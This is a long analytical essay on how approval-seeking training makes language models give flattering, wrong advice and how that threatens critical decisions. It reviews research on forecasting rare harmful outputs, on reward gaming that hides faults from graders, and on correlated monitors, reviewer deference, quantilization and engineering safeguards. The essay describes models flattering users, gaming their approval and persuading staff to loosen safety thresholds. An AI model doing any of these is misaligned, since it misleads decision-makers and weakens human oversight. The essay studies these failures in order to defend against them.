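Researchers have recently found ways to learn about rare failures without millions of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it nearly always refuses may occasionally produce dangerous instructions. The paper calls the chance of this the question's elicitation probability. Developers can estimate it even for a question that has never yet produced a bad answer, for example by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence. They can then see how the highest probabilities rise as they add more questions.

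Suppose the worst of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. The forecast would be about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 questions and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

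The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When 900 questions were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% came that close and 34% were too low. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely at scale, but not to certify a system for critical use.

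Jones and colleagues tested increases of at most a thousandfold, and they assumed people would ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. A real nuclear crisis could easily break that assumption. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 behaved far more aggressively in scenarios with a deadline, and a forecast based only on games without deadlines would have had no data on this.

A second method uses a deliberately worsened copy of the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make bad answers common, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model flatters the user in 1 of 10,000 answers to some question, and the altered copy does so in half of its answers. If the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each flattering answer, each one counts as 1/5,000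 of an answer, and the estimate is half of 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original rate.

The method matched direct measurement while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also used it successfully to estimate rates of sycophancy, but only on 20 leading questions and two small models.

Their other results show how misleading a short test can be. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests and took its most likely answer to each, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. Wording also mattered. They asked the model how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, and had another model paraphrase the question 25 times. The estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million for the original and 28% for the worst paraphrase. A model that rarely fails on one version of a missile warning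 might therefore fail far more often on the next.

Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training. They reverse the change until failures become common, measure the failure rate at that point, and extrapolate back to the trained model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of direct measurement. The method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled answers, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

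Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, present a similar method that uses only the original model and spends more samples on half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that such methods can wrongly return an estimate of zero. In their experiments on small models, methods that tend to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised more heavily, as they should be in a critical case.

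### Right once and right every time

Most published scores are averages over single attempts, which can make a model look more dependable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

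Chance alone would cause a drop of about this size. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop therefore doesn't indicate a hidden weakness in the best models, but it matters to an organisation that needs every decision to be right. Other models did much worse. For the least consistent model, the share of families with at least one success was 80.1 percentage points higher than the share with complete success.

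The exam's questions have definite answers, its graders had no reason to prefer wrong ones, and 73% of the mistakes involved visual perception. The exam therefore measures ordinary unreliability rather than approval gaming.

### When the grader likes the wrong answer

All of these methods count only detected failures. Approval-gamed errors are especially easy to miss, because training favoured them for looking right to people. If human graders find no errors in a thousand answers, the model may have made none, or several that the graders approved.

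Suppose graders recognise a gamed error with probability d. If they flag nothing in n trials, the upper limit on the rate of such errors is about 3/(n × d), instead of the 3/n that would apply if they caught every one. If graders catch only 1 in 100, three million trials with no flags show only that the model games fewer than 1 answer in 10,000. If they catch none, no number of trials helps. OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update with users came close to this last case, since the users liked the behaviour that the trial needed to expose.

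Developers can estimate d by planting errors. If graders catch all 300, the 3/n rule implies that they catch at least 99% of errors of that kind. But the errors that survive training may be harder to spot than the planted ones, as Wen and colleagues found with their detector for flawed code.

The forecasting methods don't avoid the problem. Angell and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer was sycophantic, and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge misses a subtle kind of flattery, a worsened copy of the model will produce more of it, which the judge will also miss. In Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, by contrast, the task is to write code that compares two secret passwords safely. A simple program checks whether the code uses an unsafe comparison, so a reassuring explanation can't affect the result.

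### Repairing some faults and hiding others

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong, and change it. Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that RLHF interferes with the second step. In the essay's example, software developers silence an error message instead of repairing the bug. Customers still have the same trouble, but the executive who pays for fewer messages sees a steadily improving dashboard. Nobody has to intend this, because the company will keep whatever changes reduce the messages.

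The fusion generator in the same essay involves a different failure. If the owner had asked whether the design could become a bomb, the model would have said yes, so a test of its honesty would have found nothing wrong. Rehearsals have the same limit, since they cover only the dangers that somebody thought to include.

A commenter wondered what would happen if the owner asked a broader question, such as whether sharing the plans was a good idea. That might well work, if the owner could check the answer. In Wentworth's essay, a medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the procedure is a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. If advisers keep their posts by pleasing him, the one whose story he prefers has the advantage.

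The main objection in the comments is that iteration can partly succeed, so human feedback could bring developers closer to safety even if it hides some problems. Whether this is enough depends on how hard the problem is. Wentworth replied that companies will fix easily noticed faults anyway, so extra research on RLHF would matter only in a narrow band of cases between easy and hopeless. The commenter thought this band was wider, and that finding failures early would give researchers time to develop better methods. Wentworth also put the chance that iteration fails to make very advanced AI safe close to 1. The commenter pointed out that the essay relies heavily on Christiano, who is much less pessimistic.

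Both sides could be right about what feedback does. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which testers can see 90. Training on feedback removes 60 of the visible faults and hides another 15, leaving 40 faults, 25 of them hidden. For everyday advice, that reduction may be worth having, since developers never find time to repair everything. For a critical case, the hidden faults matter most. If developers would repair every visible fault before release in either case, 25 faults would remain with feedback training and only 10 without it.

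Another commenter suggested that the real danger is an irreversible catastrophe. Iteration may eventually find a solution, but people may have only a limited number of attempts, and the problem changes as models become more capable. Wentworth agreed. When a single error would be catastrophic, all of the attempts have to come from rehearsals, near misses and lower-stakes uses of the same model.

### When a near miss stays visible

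A near miss occurs when someone acts on a wrong answer but a safeguard or good luck prevents the disaster. In the earlier risk calculation, other safeguards stopped nine out of ten catastrophes after someone had acted on gamed advice. Near misses would then be nine times as common as catastrophes, so there would be a 90% chance of a near miss before the first catastrophe.

But a near miss helps only if people recognise it. If they recognise a fraction v of near misses, their chance of getting a warning before the catastrophe is 0.9v / (0.9v + 0.1). This is 82% if they recognise half, 47% if they recognise a tenth, and 8% if they recognise one in a hundred.

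Critical cases may also be too rare to produce any warning. With the same invented figures, the chance of at least one near miss in four nuclear crises would be only about 7%. Most of the warnings would have to come from exercises and routine work.

People are most likely to recognise a near miss when a physical event exposes it, whatever the user thought of the advice.

| Gamed advice | If disaster does not follow | What reveals the error |
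|---|---|---|
| Treat a power line warning as a sensor fault | The line fails, and the others carry its load | The relay that disconnects the line |
| Believe a false missile warning | The leader waits, and no missile arrives | The missing explosion, within about half an hour |
| Stay at home with chest pain | The patient has a mild heart attack and recovers | Perhaps nothing, if the patient never sees a doctor |
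| Send the army against a protest | The crowd goes home and nobody dies | Nothing, because the crowd might have gone home anyway |

The power line example gives the strongest support for relying on correction, because its failure is a physical event that happens soon after the advice and that the assistant can't make more attractive. Correction is least reliable in the protest example. The president may be delighted with the result and rate the advice highly, so a near miss could even strengthen the fault.

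The missile warning is an intermediate case. If the leader waits, events show that the warning was false, as they did in 1979 and 1983, but launching would cause the disaster. Physical evidence therefore reveals the error in time only when somebody has resisted the advice for long enough.

Developers can't learn about the model from a physical event, however clear, unless someone connects it to the model's advice. Relay records would show when a line failed, but engineers would also need a record of what the operator asked and what the assistant replied. With patients' permission, a health service could similarly check hospital records a few days after its chatbot told people to stay at home. It would learn more about dangerous reassurance from those records than from asking the same people whether they found the answer helpful.

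## Safeguards when an error cannot be corrected

People who trust correction could argue that other safeguards will stop a gamed answer before it does harm, rather than relying on developers to repair it afterward. This argument can hold however much damage one error could do, but only if the safeguards still work on answers selected for their appeal. Several familiar safeguards rely on somebody noticing that an answer is wrong.

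### Keeping AI out of critical decisions

The simplest safeguard is not to use AI where one error would be catastrophic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to show much of this restraint anyway. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm.

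They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Organisations that tried something more complex sometimes regretted it. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

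Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed. Regulators slow adoption further. The United States requires supervision of medical devices. The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk systems, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them until at least December 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a system would have to be proven in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions.

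Approval gaming weakens this filter, because a system can build a good record by giving answers that people like. Hospitals could count the patients who had sepsis, so they discovered that the sepsis tool was failing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products do and regulators have been slow to act. Gamed advice is often more like social media. When nobody can trace a bad outcome to it, as in the earlier example of the army and the protest, the chatbot's developer may face no consequences for the error.

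*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also repeats a suspicion, which the US government denies, that officials took their 2025 tariff rates from a chatbot. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and technical staff to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone.

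The two sides are partly considering different uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked mainly at systems that institutions formally adopt to make decisions, while their critics looked at individuals asking for advice. Formal adoption can be slow while informal advice spreads quickly, and approval-gamed advice is more likely to reach a critical decision through informal use. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also leaves out military AI, so it offers little reassurance about nuclear command.

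In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. A minister can also use AI on a phone without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and three researchers who expect rapid progress agreed that current AI should not autonomously control critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decision-making. They also agreed that AI might still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability.

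Narayanan gave a more specific reason in his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology). His team measured whether AI agents behave consistently, cope with small changes, recognise their own failures and fail in ways that people can repair. Over about 24 months of new models, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concluded that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, automated and used for high-stakes work. A general-purpose agent therefore needs a person in charge when the stakes are high. That protects against the agent acting alone, but approval gaming matters most in this arrangement, because the agent's advice takes effect by convincing that person.

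Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on slow adoption, but they also want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and a wider choice of models. Resilience could reduce the harm from an error even if nobody predicted it. But in their 2026 essay, they call the policy response so far underwhelming and report finding no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which their critics also support.

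### Two checks that miss the same errors

If an organisation does use AI in critical cases, it can have several people check the advice. If two reviewers each miss 5% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). But suppose a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a sentence that misleads everybody. Then both reviewers miss 1% of errors for that shared reason and another 0.16% by chance (0.04 × 0.04). In total, about 1.2% of errors get through, nearly five times as many as when all misses are independent.

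Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. A third would reduce the share of errors missed only from 1.2% to about 1.0%, whereas three fully independent reviewers would miss about 0.01%.

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never confer. Suppose each reviewer misses a clumsy error 1% of the time and an appealing one 50% of the time, and a model makes 92 clumsy errors and 8 appealing ones. Each reviewer misses about 5 of the 100, and about 2 get past both reviewers when they work separately. If training for approval then removes 84 of the clumsy errors and none of the appealing ones, the model makes only 16 errors. That looks like a large improvement, but about 2 errors still get past both reviewers, because a single reviewer would almost always have caught the ones that training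 removed.

Even this is optimistic, because training for approval may also create new appealing errors. If the training turned 20 clumsy errors into appealing ones instead of removing them, about 7 errors would get past both reviewers.

A second check is much more useful if it doesn't depend on how convincing the answer is. A reviewer can study the original evidence and write down a conclusion before seeing the AI's recommendation. For power grids, a program can calculate whether a proposal is physically safe. A second language model is a weaker check if developers trained it on similar ratings, because it may rate the same answers highly. Narayanan and Kapoor list language models that judge the safety of proposed actions as a useful control, but the benefit depends on how much the judge's mistakes differ from those of the model it checks.

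### Why reviewers learn to defer

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a person who has to approve every AI decision will often become a rubber stamp, or else the process may be so slow that a less safe competitor wins. They prefer alternatives such as monitoring that brings in a person only when something looks wrong. Approval gaming makes this difficult too, because a gamed answer may look normal.

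It can be reasonable for a reviewer to defer to an AI system. If the AI is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no questions and the reviewer is independently wrong on 10%, they will disagree about 108 times in 1,000 decisions, and the AI will be right in 99 of those disagreements. A reviewer who tracks these outcomes will learn to defer, and will then let through all of the AI's errors, about ten in every 1,000 decisions.

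The reviewer could catch nine of those ten errors by treating disagreement as a reason to stop and gather more evidence, regardless of who is usually right. This would also cause 99 unnecessary pauses. Those pauses may be worthwhile when a single error could kill thousands of people and a pause takes an hour, but not if that hour is the only time anyone could act.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer forms an independent opinion. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may stop doing this once they have seen the AI's answer. If seeing the answer first made the reviewer accept half of the AI's errors, the pauses would catch only five of the ten.

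The order of work may therefore matter. A doctor who worked on the AI Futures Project's reply describes colleagues typing a treatment plan into a language model and asking whether it sees any problems. These colleagues have at least formed their own opinion first, but they have also revealed it to the model, which may then praise the plan. To keep the two opinions independent, an organisation could have the doctor write the plan first and withhold it from the model until the model has given its own advice.

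### A system that asks for help

Developers could build a system that asks for help in unfamiliar situations, rather than have a person check every answer. Plaut and colleagues study when this can work. In their model, the system sees a situation and either acts or asks a human mentor, who shows what they would do. The system never observes how much risk its own choices carried. It aims to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor over all its decisions, while asking for help less and less often.

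Their first theorem shows that, in general, a system must keep asking for help to protect against catastrophe. If the share of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero, there are cases in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

This holds even under local generalization, the assumption that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More exactly, the added chance of catastrophe is at most some constant times the distance between the two situations. Suppose a mentor advises parents whose children have a fever, temperature is all that matters, and the constant is 0.01 per degree. Using the mentor's advice for 39.0°C on a child with 39.2°C would then add at most 0.002 to the chance of catastrophe. That added risk is small for one child but too large to repeat thousands of times.

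The second theorem adds that the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of simplicity:

- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the situations can force on the best possible learner, when some policy in the class is always right.
- The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class includes a policy for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

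For example, the mentor might send every child above a certain temperature to hospital. The class of such threshold policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it sends the cooler of two children to hospital and keeps the warmer one at home. But its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always choose a temperature between the highest the mentor has called safe and the lowest the mentor has called dangerous, so the learner never finds the exact threshold.

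Plaut and colleagues prove that if the Littlestone dimension is finite, a system can make both the total added chance of catastrophe and the share of decisions that need a question approach zero as the number of decisions grows. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the situations are "smooth", meaning that nobody can concentrate them in a very narrow range, such as the gap around the threshold.

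The system in this result learns from what the mentor does rather than from outcomes or ratings. This avoids one of the main difficulties with correction, that someone must recognise a gamed answer after the event.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to systems that must also do useful work, in a world where one choice can permanently change what is possible later. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. A newcomer cannot tell which is which, but can ask a mentor who knows. They prove that, under similar assumptions, the system's average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking can both approach zero, without anyone resetting the system after a mistake.

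The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. The bound on total regret grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If temperature alone describes the situation, halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many decisions. With ten dimensions, it takes about four million times as many. These are worst-case limits, and a real system might learn much faster. But a long-run guarantee won't help a president who faces four nuclear warnings. A cautious system would treat each warning as unfamiliar and ask for help, so the president would still have to decide.

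### When the mentor can be flattered

In both papers, regret is measured against the mentor's performance, not against the right answer. If a mentor would make a catastrophic choice in 2% of crises, a system that copies the mentor perfectly would make the same catastrophic choices and have no regret. The 2025 paper mentions a result by Kosoy (2019) in which a system can eventually do better than its mentor, but only if the mentor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one. A mentor who shares the raters' mistakes may not meet the first condition.

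The theorems also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and responds to the situation itself, but a busy mentor would probably read the AI's description instead. If the description plays down the lack of radar confirmation, for example, the mentor may approve an action they would have rejected after seeing the radar screen. The mentor's approval then looks like independent support for the AI's mistake.

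Approval can also affect when the system asks the mentor a question. People find frequent questions annoying, especially when most turn out to be unnecessary, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to ask less often than is safe. Developers could reduce both problems by using a fixed rule to decide when the system must ask, and by sending the mentor the original data with each question. The mentor would still need the time and expertise to understand the data.

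### Choosing from ordinary answers

Training for approval goes wrong partly because it pushes hard towards the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder method called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Developers begin with a distribution of actions that they trust, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. They rank these actions by expected utility, and the system picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of always taking the best.

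With q = 0.01, a quantilizer picks from the top 1% of the trusted distribution. This makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was in that distribution, so the expected harm can't grow more than 100-fold. In general, the limit is 1/q. If the trusted distribution leads to disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer leads to disaster at most once in 10,000.

Unlike nearly every other safeguard, this guarantee doesn't depend on recognising which actions are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that people can trust a class of actions as a whole without trusting any particular action in it. Even if a dangerous action scores extremely well, the quantilizer will almost never take it if people almost never do.

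The guarantee is weaker for repeated decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, 1,000 decisions have almost a 10% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 0.1% under the trusted distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

Some systems already have a limit of this kind. A system that writes n answers and shows the one with the highest score can make any answer at most n times as likely as it would be if the system wrote only one. In the earlier example by Shapira and colleagues, choosing the highest-scoring of four answers raised the rate of agreement from 20% to 59%, below the 80% ceiling.

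That example also shows why a quantilizer may not stop flattery. Suppose the base model agrees with the forager's mistake about the mushrooms in 20% of its answers, and those answers all receive the highest scores. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then picks an agreeing answer every time, and one with q = 0.5 does so 40% of the time. The limit protects people from errors that were very rare in the base model, but language models often flatter users before any preference training.

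*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this difference with exact calculations for an imaginary system with only five possible outputs. In one version, the scoring rule overrates poor outputs that the system rarely produces. As optimisation increases, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40, so stopping early works well. In the other, the scoring rule errs on outputs close to the system's ordinary behaviour, and quality falls from the start. Even a method that strictly limited how far the system could change ended with a quality of only 0.04, although its score was 0.87. Sycophancy resembles the second case more than the first.

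Many developers try to limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a broad class of such penalties, applied to the choice of actions, can't guarantee an improvement over the original behaviour. There is always some possible environment where the penalised score rises while the true results get worse. This doesn't mean that the penalties usually fail, but in a critical case a tiny change in behaviour can have an enormous effect, as when an adviser says "go" instead of "wait" once in a thousand times.

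Experiments with quantilizers are mostly simple. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), agents moved around a small grid. One to four squares had a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty square appeared to offer 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning algorithm found the faulty square and stayed there almost all the time. A quantilizing agent earned a much higher true reward on average, but its results varied much more between runs. How selective the agent should be depended on the number of good squares, which people would not normally know in advance.

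The variation matters because someone in a critical case gets only one of those runs. The method also still needs a trustworthy distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from. Advice that human staff have given leaders in past crises might include plenty of flattery, and nobody has a record large enough to show that such advice leads to disaster only once in a million decisions.

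*Embedded Agency* also warns that performance appears to improve as people lower q, while the risk grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. If users prefer the answers from a more selective system, a company has a commercial reason to keep lowering q.

### Limiting the harm by design

The remaining approach is to limit the harm one error can do, whatever the AI outputs. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several methods from safety engineering. A fail-safe returns a system to a safe state when something goes wrong, and a circuit breaker stops it when a measurement passes a set threshold. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. Designers can also make actions reversible and follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a system access only to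 what its task requires.

Staging can turn a critical decision into a series of smaller ones. If an AI system recommends a new chemical treatment for a city's drinking water, engineers can try it first in a district with 10,000 of the city's million people. A poisonous mixture could then harm at most 10,000 people before anyone stopped it. Correction depends on limiting the harm from each error. Staging restores that limit if the damage appears before engineers start the next stage, but a mixture that caused cancer 20 years later would pass every stage.

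Developers can also release models in stages. The earlier illustration assumed that about seven people suffered an irreversible loss in the five days before OpenAI corrected the GPT-4o update. If OpenAI had first released the update to 1% of users, the same figures would give about a 7% chance of even one such loss. OpenAI would still have had to notice the fault among those users, and its earlier trial had missed it.

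A delay before an irreversible action gives people time to find an error, but the delay also does harm. Suppose 1% of a system's recommendations are disastrously wrong, each disaster does 1,000 units of harm, and waiting a day reveals 80% of these errors. Waiting then prevents an average of 8 units of harm per decision. The delay is worthwhile if it does 5 units of harm, but not in a fast epidemic, where it might do 20.

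A fail-safe also needs a safe state to return to. For a doubtful missile warning, the safe state is not to launch. For an unclear medical symptom, it's usually to see a doctor, even though many visits will be unnecessary. A fast epidemic may have no safe state, since both waiting and closing schools do harm that nobody can undo.

Limits such as circuit breakers are harder to game than human judgement because they respond to measurements rather than arguments. But people choose the threshold and can usually override it. If most stops are unnecessary, the people who work with the system will want a higher threshold, and an agreeable assistant may give them good reasons to raise it. Organisations can require a different person to approve any change, using evidence that did not come from the assistant. They also need to limit the total effect of many small actions, or a system could do great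 damage without exceeding the limit on any single action.

Designers can only build limits for dangers they have thought of, which is why Spain's automatic systems could not stop the 2025 blackout.

### Comparison with unaided people

None of these safeguards is perfect, and the people who would otherwise give the advice also make mistakes. The decision to use the AI should depend on whether adding it makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

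If officials without AI make a catastrophic choice in 1% of critical cases, an AI assistant that halves the risk from ordinary mistakes but adds 0.2 percentage points of risk from gamed advice, the figure from the earlier calculation, lowers the total to 0.7%. Using the assistant is then safer than refusing it. But if it prevents only a tenth of ordinary mistakes, the total rises to 1.1%, and the officials are safer without it.

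How much an assistant can help therefore matters as much as how often it flatters, and its usefulness in political crises is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is unpredictable. The AI Futures Project replies that human forecasting has improved a great deal since the 1980s, so there is no reason to think it has reached the limit. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI adviser on coups or missile crises offers little benefit to offset the added risk of flattery. If the AI Futures Project is right, the benefit could be large, but officials would find it harder to tell when an AI that forecasts better than they do is wrong.

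Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, this is only limited reassurance here, because a gamed answer is usually something people already want to believe.

The joint statement in Asterisk points out that an AI system may do a task well on average but, in the worst case, behave far worse than any human would. If every ministry relies on the same model, that behavior can affect all of them in the same week.

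The test suggested earlier for nuclear advice, which changes only the commander's stated belief, could also serve as a safeguard during a real crisis. An independent office could run it in minutes with fresh copies of the model, which is an advantage over human advisers, who would remember the first conversation. Nobody would need to know the right answer to run the test, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes regardless of the belief the commander states.
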